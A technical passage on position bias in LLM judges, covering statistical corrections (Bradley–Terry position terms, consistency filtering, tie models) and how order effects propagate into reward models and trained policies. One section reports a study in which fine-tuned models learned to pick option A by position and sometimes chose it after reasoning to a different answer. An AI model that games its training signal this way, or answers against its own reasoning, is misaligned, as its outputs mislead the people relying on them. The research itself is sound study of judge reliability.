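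If the judge reports probabilities, averaging the log-odds instead avoids the attenuation, as *DIAL* proves for a constant β. Suppose P is better than Q by 1 and β = 1. The judge prefers P with probability 88.1% when P comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average probability is 69.0%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.80. The log-odds are 2 and 0, which average to the true gap of 1. This works only if the probabilities are accurate. A judge that reports 99.99% when 95% would be right contributes log-odds of 9.2 instead of 2.9, which can outweigh the verdict from the other order.

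*Who can we trust?* compared using the averaged probabilities with using only which answer each average favours. With a constant β, the average is always above 50% for the answer with the higher score, so its direction is right even though its size is not. For most judges, the directions alone often ranked summaries at least as well as the probabilities did. With DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat as the judge, the rank correlation averaged 0.36 for directions and 0.33 for probabilities.

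### Keeping only consistent verdicts

Another option is to keep a swapped pair only if the same answer wins in both orders. If P is better than Q by x and the two verdicts are independent, the probabilities of a consistent result are

P wins both times: σ(x + β) σ(x − β)

Q wins both times: σ(−x − β) σ(−x + β).

Since σ(a)/σ(−a) = e^a, the odds that a consistent verdict favours P are

e^(x+β) × e^(x−β) = e^(2x).

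β cancels, and the Bradley–Terry model fits the remaining verdicts exactly, with every gap at twice its true size. The doubling occurs because an answer now has to win twice, which squares its odds. Unlike averaged gaps, these gaps add up along a chain. In the earlier four-item example, averaging wrongly put A above D. Consistent verdicts would put A 4.0 above C and D 4.4 above C, which is the right order.

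The order effect cancels even if β varies from pair to pair, which is an advantage over fitting a single β.

However, the doubling depends on the judge's errors in the two orders being independent. A deterministic LLM judge may make the same error about two answers in both orders. The table shows the gap an analyst would then find if the true gap were 1.

| Treatment of swapped pairs | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
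|---|---|---|---|
| Average the two verdicts | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Keep consistent pairs, independent errors | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Keep consistent pairs, same error in both orders | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.74 |

With independent verdicts, an answer that would win 73% of unbiased comparisons wins 88% of the consistent ones, so leaving the fitted gaps as they are can make a small lead look decisive. Halving the gaps corrects this when verdicts are independent, but shrinks them too much if the judge repeats its errors.

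Filtering also discards pairs for reasons other than bias, since verdicts can change because of the judge's randomness as well as its preference for a slot (*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, 2025). Even an unbiased judge disagrees with itself on half of all evenly matched pairs if its verdicts are independent. With a true gap of 1, the filter keeps 61% of pairs when β = 0, 50% when β = 1 and 29% when β = 2.

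Discarding pairs with inconsistent verdicts loses little information when the answers are nearly equal, because those pairs contain almost no evidence about which answer is better. It loses more when one answer is much better. At a gap of 2 and β = 0, about 98% of the consistent verdicts go to the better answer, and only about a quarter of the information about the size of the gap remains.

### Counting disagreements as ties

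*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) keeps every pair, recording a win if the same item wins in both orders and a tie otherwise. The effect of this rule depends on how the analyst treats the ties.

If a tie counts as half a win for each answer, the rule is the same as averaging verdicts. An answer that wins once and loses once gets half a point either way, so the attenuation is identical.

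Davidson's tie model does better. With independent verdicts and a constant β, the probabilities of "P both times", "Q both times" and a disagreement are in the ratio

e^x : e^(−x) : (e^β + e^(−β)).

This is exactly Davidson's model with a gap of 2x and ν = e^β + e^(−β). An analyst can fit it without discarding any pairs, then halve the fitted gaps to recover the true ones. The fitted ν gives the size of β but not its sign, because a tie no longer shows which slot won.

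Turning disagreements into ties can do harm when each question has a right answer. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which shares its title with the paper by Shi and colleagues, tested the rule on several judges. Gemini Flash improved by 4.7 percentage points, while Gemini Pro, GPT-4o and Llama gained 0.7 to 3.0 points, which could be chance. But on the adversarial items of LLMBar, a test of judges, every model lost 3 to 13 points. The rule turned correct verdicts into ties whenever the judge gave the right answer in only one order.

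### Reporting disagreements separately

*What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports disagreements between presentation orders as a separate result. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared research proposals that four language models had written on 200 topics. It judged all 1,200 pairs in both orders and chose the same winner both times in 950. In the other 250, the winner changed or at least one verdict was a tie. This "order folding" protocol includes only the 950 stable pairs in the Bradley–Terry fit.

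Keeping the 250 disputed pairs separate lets readers check how much the ranking depends on them. The ranking, from first to last, was GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and it stayed the same when the researchers counted the disputed pairs as ties. They also tried the worst case, in which the lower-ranked model wins every disputed pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then beats GPT-5.2 by 110 to 90 and DeepSeek-V3.2 beats GLM-5 by 107 to 93, but the top two models still beat the bottom two.

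Most disagreements came from close contests. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounted for 72 of them, and GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 for 16. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that reversals in close contests are poor evidence against a judge. Under the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by the gap between the two items' scores, so a reversal matters 20 times as much at a gap of 4 as at a gap of 0.2. The paper therefore predicts that a judge's overall consistency will be only weakly related to how well it ranks items by human standards.

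The counts also show that halving the gaps would be wrong for these data. Among stable pairs, GPT-5.2 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 90 to 38. If the two verdicts on each pair were independent and the gap were the same on every topic, even an unbiased judge would disagree with itself on about 95 of the 200 pairs, and a biased judge would do so on more. The actual number was 72, and all six pairs of models show this shortfall. This is probably because the better model varied by topic, so many individual proposals were further apart than the models' average scores suggest.

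### A position term for every judge

Fitting β together with the scores removes the order effect and restores the sensitivities. The data must record display order and come from a design that separates position from quality, but not every pair has to appear in both orders.

Liu and colleagues call their version OSCAR. For judge k, the log-odds of choosing the first response are

γ_k (s_first − s_second) + β_k + a_k L + f_k F.

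L compares the lengths of the two responses on a log scale. F is 1 if only the first response comes from the judge's own model family, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. The coefficients a_k and f_k measure how strongly the judge responds to length and family. A tie counts as half a win. After fitting, the researchers set the last three terms to zero and calculate how often a judge of average sensitivity would prefer one model to another.

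They tested the model on 65,208 existing judgments from four datasets. The table gives the log loss on questions left out of the fit. Lower is better, and guessing 50% every time would score 0.693.

| Dataset | Sensitivities only | With position | With position, length and family |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-House | 0.6232 | 0.4818 | 0.4813 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.6089 | 0.5045 | 0.4998 |
| MT-Bench | 0.5206 | 0.4366 | 0.4363 |
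| Chatbot Arena | 0.6147 | 0.5286 | 0.5217 |

Correcting for position alone accounts for the 14 to 23% reduction mentioned earlier. Also correcting for length and family adds little, and the extra gain is clearly distinguishable from zero only on Chatbot Arena.

These reductions overstate how much the position term improves a ranking, because the test measures how well the model predicts the judges' verdicts. If a judge nearly always picks the first slot, knowing which item came first makes its verdicts easy to predict, whether or not the scores are better.

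On MT-Bench, the fit without a position term ranks claude-v1 first and GPT-4 second. Adding the term reverses them, and the order of all six models then matches a ranking from 1,689 human votes. The position-adjusted scores also predict individual human votes slightly better, reducing log loss by about 1.5%, from 0.5687 to 0.5604 (95% interval for the reduction 0.0022 to 0.0140). Adding length and family terms brings no further improvement.

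The correction matters more for choosing judges. On three of the four datasets, adjusting for position changes which judges a developer would drop when removing the three least sensitive. On UltraFeedback, the adjustment moves Mixtral-8x7B up from 19th to 15th of 20 judges.

In the simulation described earlier, the full model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true win probabilities 94.4 to 95.2% of the time, compared with as little as 36% for the fit without bias terms. The full model also identified the best of eight candidates in 96 of 100 runs. The simulated judges followed the model's own equation, so these results support the estimation method but don't show that real judges behave this way.

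A swap test is still needed after fitting β, because it counts all changed verdicts, while β captures only a consistent lean toward the first or second version. *LLMAdBench* reports both measures for eight judges. GPT-5.4 was the only judge whose β was indistinguishable from zero in both of the study's conditions. Most of the others leaned toward the second version.

### Why a corrected judge can still disagree with people

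Correcting for position removes only the effects that change when two answers swap places. A judge that always picks the longer answer gives the same verdict in both orders and has a β of zero. Randomising the order, swapping the answers and adding a position term would all leave its preference for length unchanged.

A stable verdict can still differ from the human one. In the study of research proposals, three annotators reviewed 60 pairs on which the judge had chosen the same winner in both orders. They reached a clear majority on 39 pairs, and the judge agreed with the majority on 34 of those. The annotators also often disagreed with each other, so some of the difference is noise in the human judgments.

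*DIAL* addresses this problem in a second step, after it has estimated each judge's scores and β. It combines the judges' position-adjusted scores into one consensus score μ_i for each item and assumes that the human score is

c μ_i,

where c is a single number estimated from human votes. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit for 20 models has 19 free scores, so estimating only c takes far fewer votes. But a positive c can only stretch or compress the LLM consensus. If people would rank two models differently, this "anchored" version cannot show it.

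The adaptive version lets the human votes change the consensus as well. It minimises

(loss on human votes) + λ × (loss on LLM judgments),

where a large λ keeps the result close to the LLM consensus and λ = 0 ignores the LLMs. The method chooses λ by approximating how well each fit would predict a human vote left out of it.

Whether anchoring helps depends on the number of human votes and on how wrong the consensus is. Let Δ be the extra loss per vote from forcing human scores to follow the consensus. For N items and n votes, the paper shows that the anchored fit is expected to beat a fit to human votes alone when nΔ is below (N − 2)/2. With 20 models, the limit is 9, so if Δ is 0.01, anchoring helps up to about 900 votes and hurts beyond that.

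The researchers tested the method on Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM, a smaller set of comparisons between five language models. With all 21 judges on Chatbot Arena, both the anchored and adaptive versions agreed well with held-out human rankings, even with few human votes. A fit to human votes alone needed 800 votes to give finite scores in every test split. With only 2,000 LLM judgments, the anchored version barely improved as human votes were added, while the adaptive version kept improving.

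A different calibration method produced a similar gain, so this particular one is not essential. AtC, an existing method that adjusts scores to fit a human-derived ranking, started from the same position-adjusted consensus. Its rank correlation was 0.017 to 0.056 higher than that of human votes alone and within 0.013 of the adaptive version's.

The earlier test swapped only 5% of comparisons. The researchers also made it harder by adding eight artificial judges that picked the first slot 90% of the time, whatever the answers were. The fits with position terms remained stable, while the fits that ignored order got even worse.

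Calibration can still fail for part of the data. On Chatbot Arena's non-English prompts, a statistical test rejected the overall LLM consensus in every split where the researchers could run it with the full set of human votes. When they recomputed the consensus from non-English prompts only, the test never rejected it. The judges' rankings for those languages were acceptable, but the mostly English data had outweighed them in the overall consensus.

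### Cost, varying effects and judges that follow the slot

For a leaderboard with a randomised design, a second query may be better used on a new prompt than on the same pair in swapped order. Once the model includes β, a verdict is informative without its swapped counterpart, and the new prompt also helps average out differences between prompts. Swapping a small share of pairs is still worthwhile as a check on β. When the verdict on each pair matters, as in a test with right answers, it is necessary to ask in both orders.

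A single fitted β can distort the scores if the order effect depends on the gap. Averaging the log-odds within each swapped pair removes this effect exactly. So does keeping only the pairs where both orders give the same winner, provided the two verdicts are independent. Neither method fully corrects a skewed link. Under the shifted complementary log-log link, both leave the odd part of the log-odds, which more than doubles when the gap doubles, so the estimated gaps are still not additive.

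No correction can recover information that the verdicts lack. When two answers are nearly equal, each verdict carries only 1 − D² times as much information about quality as an unbiased judge's verdict would. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on summaries, where β is −4.70, this is 3.6%, so it would need about 28 times as many comparisons as an unbiased judge. Discarding the pairs whose verdict changes with the order does not restore the missing information. In the counts from Zhang and colleagues, Haiku's verdict changed on 908 of 1,000 pairs, so at most 92 would remain. The figure is 671 for GPT-4o-mini and 858 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

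Probabilities can preserve information that the verdicts lose. Suppose β = 4.7 and P is better than Q by 1 in log-odds. The judge prefers P with probability 99.7% when P comes first and 2.4% when it comes second. Averaging these probabilities gives 51.0%, which implies a gap of only 0.04. Averaging the log-odds, 5.7 and −3.7, gives the true gap of 1. But averaging log-odds relies on small differences between extreme probabilities, which a model may not report accurately.

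A better prompt may help more than a later correction. In *Judging the Judges*, judges prompted to reason step by step and follow a rubric gave inconsistent verdicts less often when the order was swapped than judges with the basic prompt, so the same tie rule left more verdicts with a winner. The task can matter too. Liu and colleagues found no sensitivity to quality for Mixtral-8x7B on the In-House data, even after adjusting for position, but on UltraFeedback it was more sensitive than five of the other 19 judges.

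## Consequences for reward models and trained policies

The policy is the chatbot that developers train with a reward model. An order effect in the judgments can affect the policy even though the policy writes only one response at a time.

The argument for how this happens is mostly theoretical. Researchers have measured how policies respond to simulated preferences with the wrong link function, and how much training improves judges' consistency. But none of the experiments described below varies the order effect in real AI labels and then measures the resulting policies.

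### How a reward model absorbs an order effect

Because a reward model has no input for display order, an order effect in balanced data shows up only as attenuation. If order correlates with some feature of the responses, the reward model learns a preference for that feature. (*One Bias After Another* (2026) found that strong reward models can favour an option because of its place in a list, but there the list is part of the text that the model scores.)

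Suppose a judge has β = 1 and length doesn't affect its judgments. Each prompt has a long and a short response of equal quality. The long one comes first in 80% of comparisons, perhaps because it comes from a wordier model that the software usually lists first. As with P and Q earlier, a reward model trained on these comparisons then scores the long response 0.57 higher. The reward model could equally attach this bonus to any other trait that distinguishes the two models' responses.

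Training the policy can magnify the bonus. Developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a strength τ multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best policy under this objective gives a response y a probability proportional to

π_start(y) × e^(r(y)/τ),

where π_start is the starting model and r is the reward. If the long and short responses start out equally likely, a bonus of 0.57 makes the policy choose the long one 76% of the time with τ = 0.5, and 99.7% of the time with τ = 0.1.

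Much smaller biases also matter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that when raters' condition affects their judgments, random errors mostly reduce accuracy, but a shift in a consistent direction becomes part of the reward. In its example, preference shifts from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 to the reward gap. With β = 1, that shift would occur if the long response came first in only 56.5% of comparisons. At τ = 0.1, the policy would then choose the long response 77% of the time.

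A developer who has recorded the display order can add a position term to the reward model's loss:

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected ± β),

with a plus sign if the chosen response came first and a minus sign if it came second. Training estimates β along with the rewards, and the developer discards it afterwards. In the example, this removes the bonus for length, because the short response came first often enough to separate the two effects.

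### Reward scale and the policy penalty

Attenuation is harmless if it shrinks every reward gap by the same factor. Multiplying r by 0.42 in the formula above has the same effect as dividing τ by 0.42, so a developer who tunes the penalty can undo the shrinkage without knowing it happened. If the developer instead fixes how far the policy may move, measured by KL divergence, the reward scale has no effect on the trained policy.

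The scale of the reward also doesn't matter when a system generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used this way only has to rank responses correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward is sufficient. Training a policy with a KL penalty requires more than a correct ranking, because the policy's probabilities depend on the differences between rewards.

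Order averaging distorts those distances because it shrinks small gaps proportionally more than large ones. Suppose fixing a factual error is worth 4 and each of five small improvements in style is worth 1. The training pairs differ in one of these respects at a time, and the judge has β = 2. A reward model that adds up the separate effects would value the factual fix at 2.74 and each improvement in style at 0.45. The five improvements together are worth 5, more than the factual fix, but the reward model values them at 2.25. A policy trained on this reward would prefer the wrong response, whatever the value of τ.

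*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early study of training on AI feedback, had an LLM label each pair in both orders and averaged the two results before training. Averaging prevents the reward model from attributing the order effect to another feature, but it leaves the attenuation, which would be worst with small LLM labellers because the study found more position bias in them.

Using different judges for different kinds of prompt causes another problem. The next table illustrates it with a hypothetical case in which each judge labels a separate kind of prompt and all the judges are equally sensitive to quality. The position terms are those that Zhang and colleagues measured on summaries. One response is better by 1, both are equally likely at the start, and τ = 0.5.

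| Judge | β | Fitted gap | Policy chooses the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order effect | 0 | 1.00 | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.22 | 0.99 | 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.14 | 0.75 | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.70 | 0.04 | 52% |

The policy would learn almost nothing on the last type of prompt. Lowering τ enough to correct this would make the policy move much too far on the other types.

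Some training algorithms remove differences in scale between prompts. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The formula, given in *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), implies that multiplying all the rewards for one prompt by a positive constant doesn't change the result. GRPO would therefore treat the four rows of the table alike. But it can't correct uneven shrinkage among responses to the same prompt. And if real differences in reward have shrunk to 4% of their size, dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges the reward model's errors along with those differences.

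### Learning the link from the data

An analyst who doesn't know the shape of the link can estimate it while training the policy. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, starts from the formula for the best policy. Rearranging it shows that the reward gap between two responses equals τ times the difference between their values of

log(π(y)/π_start(y)).

Every candidate policy implies a value of this difference, t, for every comparison, so the policy can be fitted directly to the choices without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used training method, does this with a logistic link. Kallus allows the link to be any increasing function, and the unknown τ becomes part of the link.

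One way to fit the model is to "profile" the link. For each candidate policy, the program sorts the comparisons by t and finds the non-decreasing curve that makes the observed choices most probable. Where the win rate drops from one comparison to the next, it merges the two and uses their average. If the sorted outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The policy's score is the likelihood of the choices under this curve. Training maximizes this score, in practice by alternating between refitting the curve and adjusting the policy.

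A second version replaces the stepped curve with a smooth local average of the outcomes. A third trains the policy to give higher t to comparisons the second response won than to those it lost. All three recover the reward only up to scale, and a limit on the KL divergence then determines how far the policy moves.

This approach can absorb a constant β. Under balanced order, the probability that the better response wins depends only on the gap, rises with it and satisfies swap symmetry, so the order-averaged curve is another symmetric link. Estimating it also corrects the uneven shrinkage, because the estimated link maps each win rate to a gap. If the display order is known, the data can instead always list the first-shown response first. The link is then σ(γx + β), which is increasing but asymmetric. The first two versions can fit this link too, but the form of the third that Kallus recommends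 requires a symmetric one.

Kallus assumes that the two responses have been shuffled. Without shuffling, long responses might come first more often. Two pairs with the same quality gap could then have different win rates, and no function of the gap alone would fit both.

### Tests with simulated preferences

Kallus tested the methods on choices simulated from the link

½σ(4(u − s)) + ½σ(4(u + s)),

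where u is the reward gap and s controls the departure from a logistic curve. Kallus uses it as a general example of a wrong link, but it is exactly the order-averaged curve for a judge with γ = 4 and β = 4s. The experiments therefore also show what happens when a training method ignores a constant order effect in balanced data.

In the first experiment, Kallus trained policies on 1,000 preference pairs to choose among 10 actions, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. With s = 0, all the methods did well. As s rose to 1.5, DPO and the ranking version, which uses a logistic loss in practice, got worse. The profiling version started lower but stayed roughly level. The version with the smooth local average did best throughout.

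The second experiment used a language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and prompts from UltraFeedback. Kallus generated two responses to each of 5,000 prompts, scored them with an existing reward model, treated those scores as the truth and simulated the choices. DPO again got worse as s increased, and the three new methods were less affected. This time the ranking version was the most stable, while the other two were noisy. Kallus ran only four repetitions and advises reading the results qualitatively.

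The largest order effect in these tests, β = 6 at s = 1.5, is larger than any value reported for a real judge, although the simulated judge is also very sensitive to quality. It reduces the curve's slope at a gap of zero to about 1% of what it would be without the order effect. Verdicts on close pairs then carry very little information, so even the robust methods lose some accuracy.

### When one link is not enough

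An order effect that depends on the pair's average score violates the assumption of a single link. The earlier judge, for example, weights the first slot by 0.8 and the second by 1.2, so the position term is −0.4 times the average score. Two pairs have the same gap of 1 and appear equally often in both orders.

| Scores | Position term | Better response wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0 | 73% |
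| 5.5 and 4.5 | −2 | 61% |

If a method assumes a single link, it has to explain both win rates with the same function of the quality gap, so it would conclude that the two good responses are closer in quality than the two mediocre ones. The resulting reward would distinguish poorly between good responses, which become more common as the policy improves.

The direction of each preference is preserved, since equally good responses still split their wins evenly. Kallus discusses a broader model in which each pair can have its own link, as long as every link gives 50% when the two rewards are equal. For flexible policies, such data generally show which response in a pair is better but not by how much. Training can still find a reward that ranks every pair correctly, but the policy that maximises that reward may not be the best policy.

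Judges with different position terms cause the same difficulty if each judges a different type of prompt. Assigning judges to pairs at random avoids this, because the average of their curves is then the same for all pairs and is still an increasing, symmetric link.

### Using only the direction of a preference

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, avoid estimating the link. Their algorithm changes the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction, has a judge compare the changed policy's behaviour with the original's several times, and takes a majority vote. If the changed policy wins, the parameters move in that direction; otherwise they move the opposite way, regardless of the size of the difference.

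The theory assumes that the link function F satisfies F(0) = ½ and F(−x) = 1 − F(x). Zhang and Ying say they adopt the second condition to simplify the presentation. The condition F(0) = ½ is essential, because the vote has to favour the better policy even when the two are nearly equal. Yet the algorithm as written lists the changed policy first in every query. If the judge favours whichever option is listed first, the changed policy can win the vote when it is worse.

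Suppose the changed policy is worse by 0.2 in log-odds. The table shows the probability that it wins the vote anyway.

| Number of votes | No order effect | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 57% |
| 101 | 16% | 93% |
| 1,001 | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% |

More votes make the wrong answer more certain. Because the algorithm keeps changes small, β will often exceed the real difference, and the policy will accept nearly every random change. Those changes point in all directions, so on average the policy does not improve.

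Alternating the order fixes this, because the average win rate then crosses 50% at a gap of zero. It also keeps the direction of each comparison correct when the slots have unequal weights, which a single unknown link cannot handle. The vote can still be wrong if the gaps vary widely between comparisons, because the judge may shrink some more than others.

Zhang and Ying tested the algorithm on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. They generated preferences from either a logistic or a linear link, while the competing methods that needed a link always assumed a logistic one. ZPG, an earlier method, estimates the size of each difference as well as its direction. The figures are average final returns, where higher is better.

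| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |

When the link was linear, Sign-SZPO lost about 50 points on each robot, which is within the margin of error, while ZPG lost about 250 to 390. These results support using only the direction when the link is unknown. They provide no evidence about order effects, because the linear link is also symmetric.

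### Judges that supply the reward directly

Some developers have a judge compare the policy's responses during training, without first fitting a reward model that scores each one separately. The display order then affects every update. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that one such judge, RRM-7B, scored 75.8 on an instruction-following test with the responses in one order and 29.6 in the other. If the better response always occupied the same slot within each version, these scores imply a position term of about 1.0 in size and a typical quality gap of only 0.14. The paper's own method randomises the order when it collects rewards for the policy.

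*ArenaRL* (2026) presents each pair to its judge in both orders, and the judge scores each response separately. If a slot adds a fixed number of points, each response receives the bonus once, so the bonus cancels. This doesn't shrink the gap between the responses, as averaging win probabilities does.

Jia and colleagues trained a judge of creative writing and then used it to train policies. They started with explanations written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored the first response higher about 60% of the time. They kept only the 500 of 1,000 pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders, and fine-tuned their own judge on both orders of each pair. Even so, the new judge preferred the second response. Reinforcement learning on balanced pairs later brought its choices close to an even split, and reweighting the updates reduced the swings from batch to batch.

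Their policy training compares each response with a reference drawn at random from the same group and gives it +1 for a win and −1 otherwise. They omit GRPO's subtraction of the group average because the rewards should already average zero. That requires the scored response to come first as often as second. If the reference always came second and the judge favored the first slot with β = 1, equally good responses would average +0.46, and training would reinforce whatever the policy wrote. Their filter for lopsided groups, with a threshold of 0.6, would often miss this.

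The policy trained this way scored 3.84 on the writing test, compared with 2.83 for one trained with GRPO and a conventional reward model. But the two runs used different training algorithms as well as different rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of display order.

### Training for order consistency

A judge can also learn a slot preference from correct labels. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained language models on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the right answer was always option A, then tested them with the answers shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B went from choosing A 26% of the time to 94%, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept their accuracy.

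Some models chose A even after working out that another answer was right. An LLM judge found this in 66% of the biased Qwen2.5-3B model's answers, although a stricter numerical check found it in only 19%. The bias toward A also spread to other subjects, and 200 further training steps with shuffled answers removed it from some models but not others. These models were answering questions, not comparing responses, but a judge trained on pairs with the better response always first could learn the same shortcut.

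*J1* (2025) trains judges with a reward for choosing the right response in both orders. If the true gap is 1 and the two verdicts are independent, a judge with no order effect is right 73% of the time in a single random order and right in both orders 53% of the time. With an order effect of β = 2, these figures fall to 61% and 26%. A judge with no order effect earns more under either reward, but requiring two correct verdicts penalises the bias more heavily.

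Later methods build the swap into GRPO. *J4R* (2025) treats the two orders as equivalent versions of one problem, because the algorithm does not link them when they are added to the training data as separate examples. It reports higher consistency and better accuracy. *MJ1* (2026) extends the consistency reward to judges of images and text. For each training example, it generates 32 answers, creates a swapped version of each and compares all 64 rewards with their common average. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) also trains judges on swapped versions of the same pair. These methods are meant to improve the judge, and a gain in its consistency does not show how much a policy trained with it would improve.

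### Policies trained on filtered AI labels

Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, tried to make a small Chinese language model write less formulaically by training it on order-consistent labels. An LLM judge compared 382 pairs of short essays in both orders and chose the same winner both times for 307 of the pairs. Qian used these consistent verdicts for DPO. After training on 89 pairs, the model scored 0.83 against its starting version on new prompts, counting ties as half, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.94. That test had only 24 comparisons and again used an LLM judge.

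Training on 240 pairs cut the median output from 237 characters to 75, although the prompts asked for about 300. The judge had chosen the shorter essay in 68% of the stable pairs, and the policy learned to be brief. Adding a term that kept the probability of the preferred essays high raised the median to 156 characters, with a score of 0.77. Filtering by order could not have prevented the collapse, because it does not remove a preference for shorter essays. Qian did not train a matching policy on unfiltered labels, so the benefit of the filter is unknown.

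*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) compares policies trained with and without a correction for bias in AI labels. The correction uses a set of human labels, and policies trained with it won more often than policies trained on the unadjusted mixture of labels. In one experiment, another language model, Qwen3-1.7B, stood in for the human raters and also judged the results. The correction covers label bias in general, so the gain cannot be attributed specifically to correcting for display order.
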